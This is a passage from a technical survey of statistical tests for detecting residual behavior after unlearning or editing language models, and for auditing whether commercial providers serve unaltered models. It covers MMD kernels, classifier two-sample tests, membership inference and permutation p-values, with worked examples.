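The Hamming kernel, which they recommend, counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. With this kernel, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences in how often each token occurs at each position. It does not depend on which tokens occur together, so the kernel is not characteristic. Suppose an evaluator asks for the locations of the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower, in that order. One model answers "Seattle, Paris" half the time and "Paris, Seattle" half the time. Another answers "Seattle, Seattle" half the time and "Paris, Paris" half the time. For both models,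 each city appears in each position half the time, so the Hamming MMD is zero, even though only the first model ever gets both locations right.

The position of a leaked word also affects MMD². If the word always comes at the same point in the answer, a difference of four percentage points in how often it appears adds $0.04^2 = 0.0016$. If that difference is spread evenly over ten positions, it adds only $10 \times 0.004^2 = 0.00016$. A trivial difference can also look large. If one model begins every answer with an extra token, such as a space, all the later tokens move one position along, and two answers with the same wording may match almost nowhere.

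A kernel based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, should tolerate such shifts. The version Gao and colleagues tried, $e^{-\text{distance}}$, detected changes to Llama-3 8B only about 15% of the time, probably because the score falls so fast with distance. Two texts ten edits apart score less than 0.0001, so in practice the kernel is close to exact matching.

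The evaluator can also compare sentence embeddings. A separate network, the encoder, maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors, and the evaluator applies a linear or Gaussian kernel to those vectors. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) represents users' questions this way to detect attempts to copy a model through many individually plausible queries. Embeddings are useful for testing residual behavior because a leak can count as a match however the model words it. But the Gaussian kernel's guarantee covers only the vectors. If an encoder gives nearly the same vector to "it stands in Seattle" and "it stands in Paris", the test will barely detect the difference that matters most. A better kernel can't make up for a poor embedding. In *MMD-Flagger* (2025), which uses MMD to detect false statements by language models, linear and Gaussian kernels on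 averaged word embeddings both scored between 0.40 and 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues designed their test for people who pay companies to run publicly released models. Such a company might save money by quantizing the model (storing its weights with fewer bits) without telling anyone. Both the customer and an unlearning evaluator want to know whether a model's outputs match those of a reference model.

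They first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. They used 25 prompts, each a request to continue a short Wikipedia passage in one of five languages. They drew 250 completions of up to 50 tokens from each model, an average of 10 per prompt, and repeated the experiment with ten sets of prompts. With the Hamming kernel, the test's median power was 77.4%.

Results vary widely around the median. The table shows how often the test detected three kinds of change, including a watermark (a slight bias in word choice that makes the text traceable). The last column gives the false positive rate, measured by comparing the original model with itself.

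| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| OLMo 7B | 47% | 99% | 36% | 6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75% | 63% | 24% | 6% |

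The Hamming test was also weak against fp16, a 16-bit version of weights that normally take 32 bits. Its power improved only slowly as the samples grew, while other tests in the comparison eventually reached full power. The change was therefore detectable, but mostly in a form that the Hamming kernel does not capture. When a test with this kernel fails to reject, the evaluator learns something about token frequencies at each position and much less about the rest of the text.

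Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies were running in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is one company's service for one model. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as faithful, so an endpoint had to differ from both to fail. At least half of ten repeated tests also had to reject it at the 1% significance level. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's. Testing one endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

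The test statistic estimates a distance, so it also indicates how large a difference is. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from the official weights, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. These distances are hard to interpret as differences in quality, though. On programming exercises, differences in MMD explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. Two versions of Llama-3.1 8B both failed nearly every exercise but were far apart, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

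A small distance doesn't reliably indicate a shared origin either. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) used the Hamming MMD to rank the possible parents of each of 22 models that developers had derived from other models. The true parent came first in 14 cases, and in the other eight, another model's text was closer than the parent's. This is a reason for caution with relative MMD tests, which are used to test whether an edited model is closer to the reference or to the original.

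### Fine-tuning and edits meant to be local

The fine-tuning experiment bears most directly on editing. Brief training on code detectably changed Llama-3 8B's continuations of Wikipedia passages. Gao and colleagues used only 1,000 training examples and a learning rate of one millionth, so each step changed the weights very little. The change was easier to detect when they trained on other Wikipedia passages instead. They conclude that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one kind of text, and suggest that this may matter for unlearning and editing.

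Many unlearning methods fine-tune the whole model, so on unrelated prompts a sensitive test will probably reject the null hypothesis that the edited model equals the original, even if the edit did no harm. A rejection there shows only that the edit was not perfectly local. To find out whether it did damage, the evaluator needs a measure with a clear meaning, such as the share of neighboring facts the model still gets right.

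The comparison with the never-trained reference has the same problem, because the edited model has been through extra training steps that leave their own traces in its text.

A sham edit would help separate the effects of the editing procedure from those specific to the target. The evaluator applies the same procedure to the original model, with neutral material in place of the forget set, and measures how far the outputs move. If the real edit moves outputs on unrelated text no further than the sham edit does, the shift probably comes from the procedure and has little to do with the target.

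In this experiment, Gao and colleagues tested full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, but not methods like ROME that change a single layer. They report how often the test detected the fine-tuning, which does not measure how much the text changed, so a reader might not have noticed any difference.

### Missed changes and false alarms

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran the Hamming test with a very similar set-up and found it less effective. On smaller models, its power to detect 8-bit quantization stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, the false positive rate. The table above shows the same weakness in some small models, such as Gemma-2 9B. On larger models, the test worked when every output came from the quantized version. When only 20% of outputs did and the rest came from the original, power fell to about 5%.

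An edited model that occasionally leaks is much like a mixture of the original model and the reference. If a share $w$ of a model's outputs comes from a second distribution and the rest from the reference, its MMD² from the reference is $w^2$ times that of the second distribution. A share of 20% therefore gives only 4% of the second distribution's MMD². In the running example, the edited model leaks as often as a mixture of 4.5% original and 95.5% reference would. Its MMD² from the reference is 0.0032, which is 0.2% of the original model's 1.58.

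The test can also reject when the weights are the same. Cai and colleagues warn that the MMD between two copies of one model can be large if they run on different inference software, the programs that generate text from a model's weights. They cite a reputable provider, Together.ai, as an example, but the evidence is weak because they give no false alarm rate and all of Together's endpoints passed the audit by Gao and colleagues. Another of their experiments is more convincing. Two copies of a model should produce identical text with greedy decoding, but for Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B, outputs from commercial services did not exactly match those from a local copy on any of 100 prompts. Cai and colleagues attribute this to small irregularities in GPU arithmetic and differences between the providers' software, although undisclosed changes to the weights could also have contributed.

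Hidden instructions can have the same effect. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of five small models fixed and added a system prompt, the text that a provider can place before a user's request. Even a single space as the system prompt made the Hamming test reject three of the five models. Such additions are common. Token counts for 44% of the 75 commercial endpoints they checked did not match what the official format would produce.

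In all these cases the outputs do differ, so the rejection is correct, but the weights are not the cause. Before attributing a rejection to an edit, an evaluator should make sure that nothing else differs between the two models. Both should run on the same version of the same inference software, on the same type of hardware and at the same numerical precision, with identical system prompts and decoding settings. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, can cause a rejection by itself. Gao and colleagues detected a change from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 at least 97% of the time.

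The chat template, the standard text that software wraps around each prompt, also needs checking. The default template for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date, so samples collected on different days come from slightly different prompts. Gao and colleagues noticed that the providers' token counts did not match this template and switched to an older one that did. If the two models have to run on different systems, the evaluator can run the reference model on both and test the two sets of outputs against each other. A rejection rate well above 5% would mean that differences between the systems alone are causing false alarms.

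Two other methods avoid some of these difficulties. *DiFR* (2025) fixes the random seed, so two copies of a model should make almost the same choice at every token. This helps a customer check whether a provider is serving the right weights, but an edited model and its reference have different weights by design. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose a test that needs token probabilities from the reference but only text from the other model. For each prompt, the test ranks one output from the tested model among many from the reference by how unlikely its tokens are under the reference. If the models match, the ranks are spread evenly. Zhu and colleagues found that this test had more power than the Hamming test in every setting they tried.

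### MMD on tool choices

Many models now work as agents that can call software tools, for instance to send an email or add an event to a calendar. An evaluator can sort their outputs by which tool they call, which doesn't depend on wording. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the model is asked to schedule a team meeting and can choose among four tools that do the same job under different names, such as "create_event" and "schedule_meeting". Models have stable preferences among such tools. Wang and colleagues ran each model 50 times on each of 20 tasks, shuffled the order of the tools each time, and recorded which one it called, if any.

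Their kernel returns 1 if two records have the same task and the same choice, like the kernel in the running example. MMD² is again a sum of squared differences in frequency. The sum splits by task, so the evaluator can see which tasks contributed most to a rejection.

With 36 open models, the test on tool choices rejected equality for all 630 pairs of different models and for none of the 36 comparisons of a model with itself. The Hamming test on text did equally well. Their results differed when Wang and colleagues added system prompts of three lengths to five models without changing the weights. Any rejection in these 15 tests was a false alarm. The test on tool choices gave one false alarm (7%), MMD on sentence embeddings three (20%), Zhu and colleagues' rank test eight (53%), and the Hamming test ten (67%). Fifteen tests is a small sample, and a longer set of agent-style instructions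 caused the test on tool choices to give false alarms for two of six models.

The tool-choice test did not detect quantization to 8-bit weights in either of two models, and it detected quantization to 4-bit weights in one of them. When Wang and colleagues blended outputs of GPT-4o-mini into those of GPT-4o, the test detected the mixture when GPT-4o-mini's share was 60% but not when it was 50%. The distances they report fit the rule that MMD² is proportional to the square of the share. At a 70% share, the distance above the same-model level was 48% of its value at a 100% share, close to the predicted 49%.

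In one of their experiments, they trained a small model to imitate a larger one's choices on 48 tasks. The test found no significant difference between the two models on those tasks (p = 1.00), but it rejected equality on 12 new tasks (p = 0.013). If a developer tunes an unlearning method until the model matches the reference on a known set of prompts, the model may likewise differ on others, so the evaluator should withhold some prompts from the developer.

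Wang and colleagues tested for the replacement of whole models, but an edit to a single fact may not change tool preferences. A test of tool choices could then miss the old fact even if it appeared in every answer. Tool choices are more useful when the edit targets a choice, for example when a developer has trained an agent to stop using a particular payment service. If that service is one of the options, the leak rate is how often the agent chooses it, and the evaluator can compare that rate directly with the reference's.

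## Training a classifier to tell two models apart

An MMD test depends on a kernel that the evaluator chooses in advance, and a poor choice can hide the difference that matters. A classifier two-sample test instead learns from the outputs which features distinguish the models. The evaluator trains a classifier to predict which model produced each output, then measures its accuracy on outputs it was not trained on. If the two models behave identically, no classifier can do better than chance on average.

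### The procedure and its p-value

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the test in five steps:

1. Collect the same number of outputs from each model and label each output with the model that produced it.
2. Shuffle the outputs and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy, the share of held-out outputs it labels correctly.
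5. Compare the accuracy with 50%.

If the models are identical, the classifier labels each held-out output correctly with probability 1/2, so the number of correct labels out of $n$ follows a binomial distribution. For large $n$, the accuracy is roughly normal with mean 1/2 and standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. If the classifier labels 56% of 200 held-out outputs correctly, the standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points, so the result is 1.7 standard deviations above chance and the one-sided p-value is about 0.045. The same accuracy on 100 outputs gives a p-value of about 0.115. The exact binomial test is just as easy to run and gives slightly higher p-values, 0.052 and 0.136, so the first result is no longer below 0.05.

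Outputs used to train the classifier can't also be used in the test. Training on more of them gives a better classifier but leaves fewer held-out outputs, which makes a given accuracy weaker evidence that the models differ. The evaluator can try several classifiers on the training set, but choosing the one that does best on the held-out set would raise the false positive rate.

If both models answer the same prompts, the two answers to each prompt should go together in either the training set or the test set. If they are separated, a classifier trained on the edited model's answer will tend to label the reference model's similar answer "edited" too, which can push its test accuracy below 50%.

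The classifier doesn't need to be large. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a network with 20 hidden units to distinguish conference papers on Bayesian methods from those on deep learning, and tested it on about 200 held-out papers. Their test had a power of 1.00, compared with 0.91 for the standard MMD test and 0.26 for a faster version of it.

### What the accuracy measures

The best possible classifier assigns each output to the model more likely to produce it. With equal numbers of outputs from each model, its accuracy is

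$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of outputs. If an evaluator looks only at whether an output leaks, the distance between the original model and the edited model in the running example is 0.85, and the best accuracy is 92.5%.

A trained classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so its accuracy gives a lower bound on the distance between the models. If its true accuracy is 56%, one model produces some kind of output at least 12 percentage points more often than the other. An accuracy near 50% shows only that this classifier, with this much training data, could not reliably tell the models apart.

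To find out how the two models' outputs differ, Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest examining the classifier's estimated probabilities and reading the outputs it labeled most confidently. Some classifiers can also be inspected to see which features they rely on, such as the weight a linear model gives to each word. When testing for residual behavior, this inspection matters more than the p-value. A classifier that relies on the word "Seattle" has probably detected a leak, but one that relies on "I'm sorry" has detected refusals, and one that relies on answer length may have detected only a change in style.

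### Why the standard test misses rare leaks

In the running example, the edited model leaks 5% of the time and the reference 1%. The best classifier that looks only at leaks labels an output "edited" if it leaks and "reference" if it doesn't. It correctly labels 5% of the edited model's outputs and 99% of the reference's, so its accuracy is 52%. To distinguish this from the 50% expected by chance, with 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about 1,930 held-out outputs per model, plus the training set. Comparing the two leak rates directly takes about 220 outputs per model.

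Most of this gap comes from how the evaluator computes the p-value. This classifier's accuracy on a balanced held-out set equals one half plus half the observed difference in leak rates, so both tests use the same information. But the classifier answers "reference" almost every time, so its accuracy rises if the shuffle happens to put extra reference outputs in the held-out set. The binomial distribution allows for this noise. Holding out exactly 220 outputs from each model removes this noise, and the accuracy for identical models with a 3% leak rate then has a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, while the binomial formula assumes 2.4.

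The evaluator should therefore hold out the same number of outputs from each model and use Fisher's exact test or a permutation test to compare how often the classifier labels each model's outputs "edited". With the perfect classifier, this again requires about 220 held-out outputs per model.

The classifier has to learn to recognize leaks from few examples. A training set with 100 outputs per model would contain about five leaks from the edited model and one from the reference, possibly all worded differently. An evaluator who already knows the targeted answer should count how often it appears in each model's outputs and use a classifier to look for differences nobody anticipated.

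### Testing scores and learning a kernel

Accuracy also ignores how confident the classifier is. Suppose the evaluator has 100 outputs from the edited model, five of which leak, and 1,000 from the reference, ten of which leak. Even a leaking output is then more likely to come from the reference, so the most accurate classifier always answers "reference". It is right 91% of the time, as it would be if the models were identical. Its estimated probabilities still reflect the difference between the models, because it gives a leaking output a 33% chance of coming from the edited model and any other output only 9%.

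The simplest test that uses that difference compares the classifier's average scores on the two models' held-out outputs. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the fact that a perfect classifier's odds equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by a known constant. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an output is under one model than under the other. In the balanced running example, it is 5 for a leak and 0.96 for anything else. When both distributions are known, a test based on this ratio is the most powerful one possible, and the classifier approximates the ratio.

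Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, calculated how much power a test loses by using accuracy when two normal distributions differ only in their means and the classifier is linear. Kim and colleagues published a later version of the study in 2021. The power of the accuracy test depends on the sample size, the number of features and the size of the difference in the same way as the power of the best possible test, but with a worse constant. For small differences in many features, the accuracy test needs about 1.8 times as many samples to reach the same power (after correcting the variance of the accuracy, which the 2016 version overstates by a factor of two). This is a modest increase, but the result applies to a shift that affects every output slightly, which is very different from a rare leak.

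Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* that both classifier tests are forms of MMD, so training a classifier is one way to learn a kernel from data. If the kernel is 1/4 when the classifier labels both outputs "edited" and 0 otherwise, the MMD equals the distance between the accuracy and 50%. If the kernel is the product of the two outputs' scores, the MMD is the difference between the two models' average scores.

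Liu and colleagues learn the kernel directly. They pass each output through a neural network $\phi$ and use

$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\epsilon)\,\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(y)) + \epsilon\big]\,q(x,y),$$

where $\kappa$ and $q$ are simple kernels, such as Gaussian ones, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The factor $q$ compares the raw outputs, so the kernel can still register differences that the network ignores. They train the network to maximize the estimated squared MMD divided by its standard deviation, which approximately maximizes power in large samples. The test itself then uses held-out data.

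A learned kernel has an advantage over a classifier because training fixes only how it represents outputs, not the whole decision rule. The held-out data still determine which differences count. In experiments on simulated data, particle physics data and images, learned kernels had more power than simple kernels, and training for power worked better than training for classification. These experiments did not include language models. To detect a rare leak, the kernel's network would still need enough examples of the leak to learn from.

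### Detecting that a model has unlearned something

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to distinguish unlearned models from the originals. They tested two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU. NPO trains a model away from its old answers, while RMU pushes its activations on the forget set toward a random direction. The test questions covered both hazardous knowledge, which the models were meant to forget, and unrelated general knowledge. The paper reports accuracies above 90% even on the unrelated questions.

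The classifier's accuracy depends on its input. For text answers to the general-knowledge questions after RMU, Wizwand's benchmark listing *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)* gives accuracies of 54% for Zephyr-7B, 79% for Llama-3.1-8B, 77% for Qwen2.5-14B and 96% for Yi-34B. An accuracy of 54% would differ significantly from chance only with about 500 held-out answers. With activations from just before the model's final output, accuracy was generally above 90%, according to Papernotes' summary of the paper, *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*. Chen, Pal and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models, but the four models come from different families, so these figures can't separate the effect of size from other differences.

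Accuracy also depended on the training prompts. On Llama, a classifier trained only on the hazardous questions was 95% accurate on new questions of that kind but 52% on general ones. When half the training prompts were general questions, accuracy on them rose to 79%. So if a classifier never trained on unrelated prompts, an accuracy near 50% on them is weak evidence that an edit had no side effects.

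All these comparisons are with the original model, so they don't show whether any targeted behavior remains. A model that had forgotten everything it was meant to forget could be just as easy to tell apart from the original. To test for residual behavior, an evaluator would need to train the same classifier on outputs from the unlearned model and the reference model that was never trained on the targeted data, and then check which differences the classifier relies on.

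*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require a trained classifier. It is meant for developers who want to know whether a provider has changed a commercial model without telling them. The researchers generate fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, score each text on fixed features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, and use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the two models' texts on each feature. Simple features were enough to distinguish several OpenAI models.

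Testing many features creates many chances for a false positive. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 features and a significance level of 0.05, at least one p-value must be 0.0025 or lower. Another remedy, Fisher's method, combines the p-values into one but assumes that the tests are independent. Features of the same text are usually related, so the combined p-value can be too small. These features are also poorly suited to detecting narrow edits, because replacing "Seattle" with "Paris" would hardly affect sentiment or vocabulary.

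### Detecting edited facts

A related task is to identify which facts someone has edited in a single model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) applied four editing methods to two models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and collected the successful edits. For each fact, a classifier received the model's last-layer activations and its 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. The classifier was trained on just 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

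The study measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged facts that were edited with the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged. Guessing gives about 50. The classifier scored between 91 and 98 on facts edited with ROME, which changes one middle layer, and between 74 and 89 on facts edited with MEMIT, a version of ROME that makes many edits at once. Edits from two methods that use a separate network to compute the weight changes were harder to detect, with scores from 54 to 81.

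As a control, which any test of this kind needs, the researchers trained the same classifier on the same two lists of facts using features from the unedited model. It scored between 46 and 50, so it found no difference between the lists apart from editing.

The classifier worked almost as well on fine-tuned versions of the same models. However, it could fail badly when trained on edits from one dataset and tested on edits from another. For MALMEN, one of the harder methods, the score fell to 26 on GPT-J and 7 on GPT-2 XL.

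The edited facts were detectable mainly because the models had become unusually confident about them. That confidence comes from the new answer and shows little about the old one. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) comes closer to measuring residual behavior. It studies edits that state the new fact in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. A classifier that saw only the ten highest output probabilities detected these edits with F1 scores above 80 on three models. In GPT-J, more than 60% of the answers that had ranked first before the edit were still among the ten most probable afterwards.

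Old facts can also be recovered after a model's weights are edited. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) identified the new answer from the modified weights alone with up to 99% accuracy, and reversed up to 94% of edits without any information about what had been edited. An edited model can therefore pass a test on its outputs even though someone with access to its weights could restore the old answer.

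### Membership inference as a test on single examples

The detectors for edited facts compare different examples within one model. So does membership inference, which tries to guess whether a model trained on a particular example. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) describes the version for unlearning as a game. A challenger trains a model, makes it unlearn a forget set, and then flips a coin to choose an example from either the forget set or data the model never saw. An attacker receives the example and the unlearned model, and guesses where the example came from.

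If the attacker can't beat 50% accuracy, it has found no difference in how the model treats forgotten and unseen examples. The two groups must be similar to begin with, or the attacker can win by noticing, for instance, that one group is newer. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends the game to three classes, so the attacker must also recognize examples the model was supposed to keep.

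A simple attack applies the same threshold, such as a minimum confidence, to every example. But a model may be confident on an example either because it was trained on it or because the example is easy for any model. Stronger attacks therefore train many "shadow models". Some learn and then unlearn the example, and the others are never trained on it. The attacker then checks which group the unlearned model's score for that example fits better.

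Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, used this approach and focused on examples that models tend to memorize. They report the share of forgotten examples the attack identified when it wrongly flagged only 1% of unseen ones, a setting at which guessing would identify 1%. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the attack identified at least 20% of the targeted images in two standard datasets. For short word sequences in a language model, it identified up to 54%.

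Average accuracy over randomly chosen examples can hide a rare leak. If half the test examples are forgotten and half are unseen, an attack that identifies one forgotten example in 20 with certainty and guesses on everything else is only about 51% accurate overall. The remedy is to look at the few examples with the strongest signal.

Naderloui and colleagues run a second attack, which tries to tell whether a response to an example came from an unlearned or a retrained model. This is a classifier two-sample test for each example, and it comes closer to a test for residual behavior than their first attack, which can succeed because unlearning went too far. If a model becomes much worse on forgotten examples than on unseen ones, an attacker can pick out the forgotten examples by their poor scores. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues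 (2025) looked for such traces in 258 models and identified forget-set examples with up to 99% accuracy. Identifying these examples reveals what a developer tried to remove, even when nobody can retrieve the information itself.

### When a failed attack looks like forgetting

A failed attack may mean that the model has forgotten the example or that the attack was weak. *Statistical MIA* (2026) argues that audits often confuse the two, and illustrates how high overall accuracy can hide errors in a small group. In its illustration, an attack classifier is 99% accurate overall, but only 10% of the examples are ones the model never trained on. If nearly all the errors fall in that group, the classifier mislabels close to 10% of the unseen examples as remembered. By the same arithmetic, if remembered examples were the small group, up to 10% of them could be mislabeled as forgotten.

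*Statistical MIA* compares whole groups of examples instead. It treats the forget set as a mixture of examples that look like training data and examples that look unseen, estimates the share that look unseen, and resamples the data to get a confidence interval.

The method assumes that a forgotten example looks like one of the two known groups. Deepak and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, since unlearning can leave a pattern that neither group has.

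### Calibrating an attack against retraining

Even a model retrained without the forget set may not give an attack exactly 50% accuracy, because the forget set and the unseen examples can differ by chance. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, correct for this with an idea from cryptography. They split the data into a retain set, a forget set and a test set the same size as the forget set. The model trains on the first two and then unlearns the forget set. The attack's advantage is

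$$\mathrm{Adv} = \Big|\operatorname{avg}_s\big[\Pr(\text{“forgotten”} \mid \text{forget example}) - \Pr(\text{“forgotten”} \mid \text{test example})\big]\Big|,$$

where the average runs over every possible split $s$ and the probabilities describe how often the attack answers "forgotten". They define unlearning quality as 1 minus the largest advantage of any efficient attack.

The attack's advantage against a retrained model is exactly zero when averaged over splits. Suppose the attack tends to label pictures of ships "forgotten", and the forget set contains more ships than the test set. The attack then appears to work even on a retrained model. If the two sets are swapped, the retrained model still learns from the same retain set, so the bias has the same size in the opposite direction, and the two biases cancel in the average.

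Trying every split is impossible, but one split and its swapped version are enough to keep this property. Tu and colleagues prove that if the evaluator used two random splits instead, some attack would, under mild conditions, have an advantage of 1 even against retraining. The swap saves only a limited amount of compute, because the evaluator has to train a second original model, which takes about as much compute as training a reference.

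They tested the method on an image classifier that had to unlearn 10% of its training data. Full retraining scored 0.993, where 1 is ideal, and the best approximate method, SSD, scored 0.888. A model that had unlearned nothing scored 0.587, although a perfect attack would have brought it much closer to zero. Two methods that adjust only the model's last layer scored slightly lower, at 0.574 and 0.576. In this experiment, a score of 0.6 was barely better than doing nothing, so it shouldn't be read as partial success. An evaluator should therefore also run every attack on the original model, to see how much the attack can detect when all the information is still there.

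Tu and colleagues also link the score to the formal definition of unlearning. If a method achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning, no attack can have an advantage above

$$2\left(1 - \frac{2-2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the limit is about 0.10. Once $e^{\varepsilon}$ reaches 3, the limit is at least 1, which any attack satisfies. The running example is past that point because the ratio between its leak rates is 5. In their experiments, the models trained with a formal privacy guarantee had $\varepsilon$ of 50 or more. The scores fell as $\varepsilon$ rose, as the theory suggests, but the experiments could not test the limit at values this large.

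## Computing p-values by permutation

To turn a test statistic into a p-value, an evaluator has to know how large the statistic gets by chance when the two models behave identically. Formulas for this exist for a few statistics, such as a classifier's accuracy on held-out outputs and, if the scores are independent, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap. MMD has no usable formula. For large samples from equal distributions, the estimated MMD² behaves like a weighted sum of infinitely many chi-squared variables, and the weights depend on the distribution of the outputs, which the evaluator doesn't know (Chatterjee, 2025, *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test*).

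*Fast Two-Sample Testing with Analytic Representations of Probability Measures* (2015) describes a gamma approximation to the test statistic's null distribution. It usually works well but is not guaranteed to become accurate as samples grow. Chatterjee changes the statistic so that its null distribution is approximately normal, but only for large samples. A permutation test needs neither approximation because it builds the null distribution from the outputs the evaluator already has.

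### The algorithm

1. Pool the outputs of both models and compute the statistic with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels, keeping the number of outputs per model the same, and recompute the statistic.
3. Repeat the second step until there are $B$ reshuffled values.
4. Count how many of them are at least as large as the real one, and call this number $b$.

The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}.$$

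If 19 of 999 reshuffled values are at least as large as the real one, p is 20/1000, or 0.02.

The method relies on exchangeability: reordering the pooled outputs doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent outputs from two identical models are exchangeable, so every assignment of labels is as likely as the real one. The real statistic is then equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ values, and it falls in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any statistic and any sample size, so Ribero and colleagues could use it for a family of new statistics. A badly chosen statistic reduces power but doesn't raise the false positive rate.

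After each shuffle, the evaluator has to repeat every step that used the labels. If the evaluator chose a kernel because it best separated these two samples, they must choose again each time or choose the kernel using separate outputs. A classifier trained on separate outputs doesn't need retraining, and the evaluator shuffles only the held-out labels. For MMD with a fixed kernel, the similarities don't depend on the labels, so the evaluator can compute them once and redo only the sums.

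### A case small enough to count

Suppose a grader scores four outputs from each model for how clearly they show the targeted behavior. The edited model's outputs score 9, 7, 6 and 5, and the reference's score 4, 3, 2 and 1. There are $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ ways to split eight outputs into two groups of four. Only the real split gives the edited model an average this high, so the one-sided p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. This is the smallest p-value possible with four outputs per model. If the 5 and the 4 were swapped, two splits would give the edited model an average at least as high as the observed one, and p would be 2/70.

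MMD doesn't change when the two groups trade labels, so its smallest possible p-value here is also 2/70, about 0.029.

Yes-or-no data produce ties. If three of the edited model's four outputs leak and none of the reference's do, 5 of the 70 splits put all three leaks on the edited model's side, and p is 0.071. Hemerik and Goeman (2014) note in *Exact testing with random permutations* that ties often make a permutation test's false positive rate lower than the stated level. Fisher's exact test is this test applied to leak counts.

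With 100 outputs per model there are about $9 \times 10^{58}$ splits, so evaluators draw reshuffles at random.

### Why the formula adds one

It is tempting to report $b/B$, the share of reshuffled values that reach the real one. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this raises the false positive rate. At a threshold of $\alpha$, the true rate is

$$\frac{\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor + 1}{B+1},$$

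where the brackets mean rounding down. For 100 reshuffles and a threshold of 5%, that is 5.9%. Gao and colleagues leave out the added one in their published algorithms, but in their main experiments they used 1,000 simulated values, for which the rate is 5.1%. The error matters much more at strict thresholds. With 100 reshuffles and identical models, $b$ is zero about once in 101 tests, and a p-value of zero passes any threshold.

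Random reshuffling also adds noise to the p-value. If the p-value from all possible splits were 0.05, the estimate from 999 reshuffles would have a standard error of about 0.007, so two evaluators with the same outputs could reach opposite conclusions. With 9,999 reshuffles, the standard error falls to about 0.002. It is best to fix the number of reshuffles, $B$, and the random seed beforehand.

The evaluator can't pick only reshuffles that look well mixed. Hemerik and Goeman stress that the allowed reshuffles must form a group, meaning that undoing one or combining two always gives another allowed reshuffle. "Balanced" reshuffles, which put half of each model's outputs on each side, break this rule. In the example above, 36 of the 70 splits are balanced. Balanced splits cancel out any chance difference between the two samples, so the real statistic looks too extreme beside them and the test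 gives too many false positives.

### Simulating the null from the reference model

In most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues obtained p-values without permutation. They drew both samples from the reference model, computed the MMD, and repeated this 1,000 times to see how large it gets by chance. They drew these samples from a pool of 15,000 completions per prompt for each reference model, or 375,000 for a set of 25 prompts. A permutation test would have needed only the 500 completions being compared.

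Gao and colleagues warn that permutation may reduce power, but power was similar when they repeated their experiments on two models with 100 reshuffles. An outside evaluator who pays for each output should therefore use permutation. A developer who wants to test dozens of edits against one reference may prefer simulation, because they can reuse the simulated values for every edited model tested with the same prompts and sample size.

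Simulation also automatically reproduces how outputs are distributed across prompts, but in a permutation test the evaluator has to preserve that distribution when shuffling.

### Shuffling within prompts

If the evaluator draws a new random prompt for every output, as in Gao and colleagues' formal set-up, they can shuffle all the labels together. Many evaluations instead use a fixed list of prompts and take the same number of completions from both models for each prompt. Answers to different prompts, such as one about the Space Needle and one about Carmen Montenegro, are then not exchangeable, so the evaluator should shuffle labels only among completions of the same prompt.

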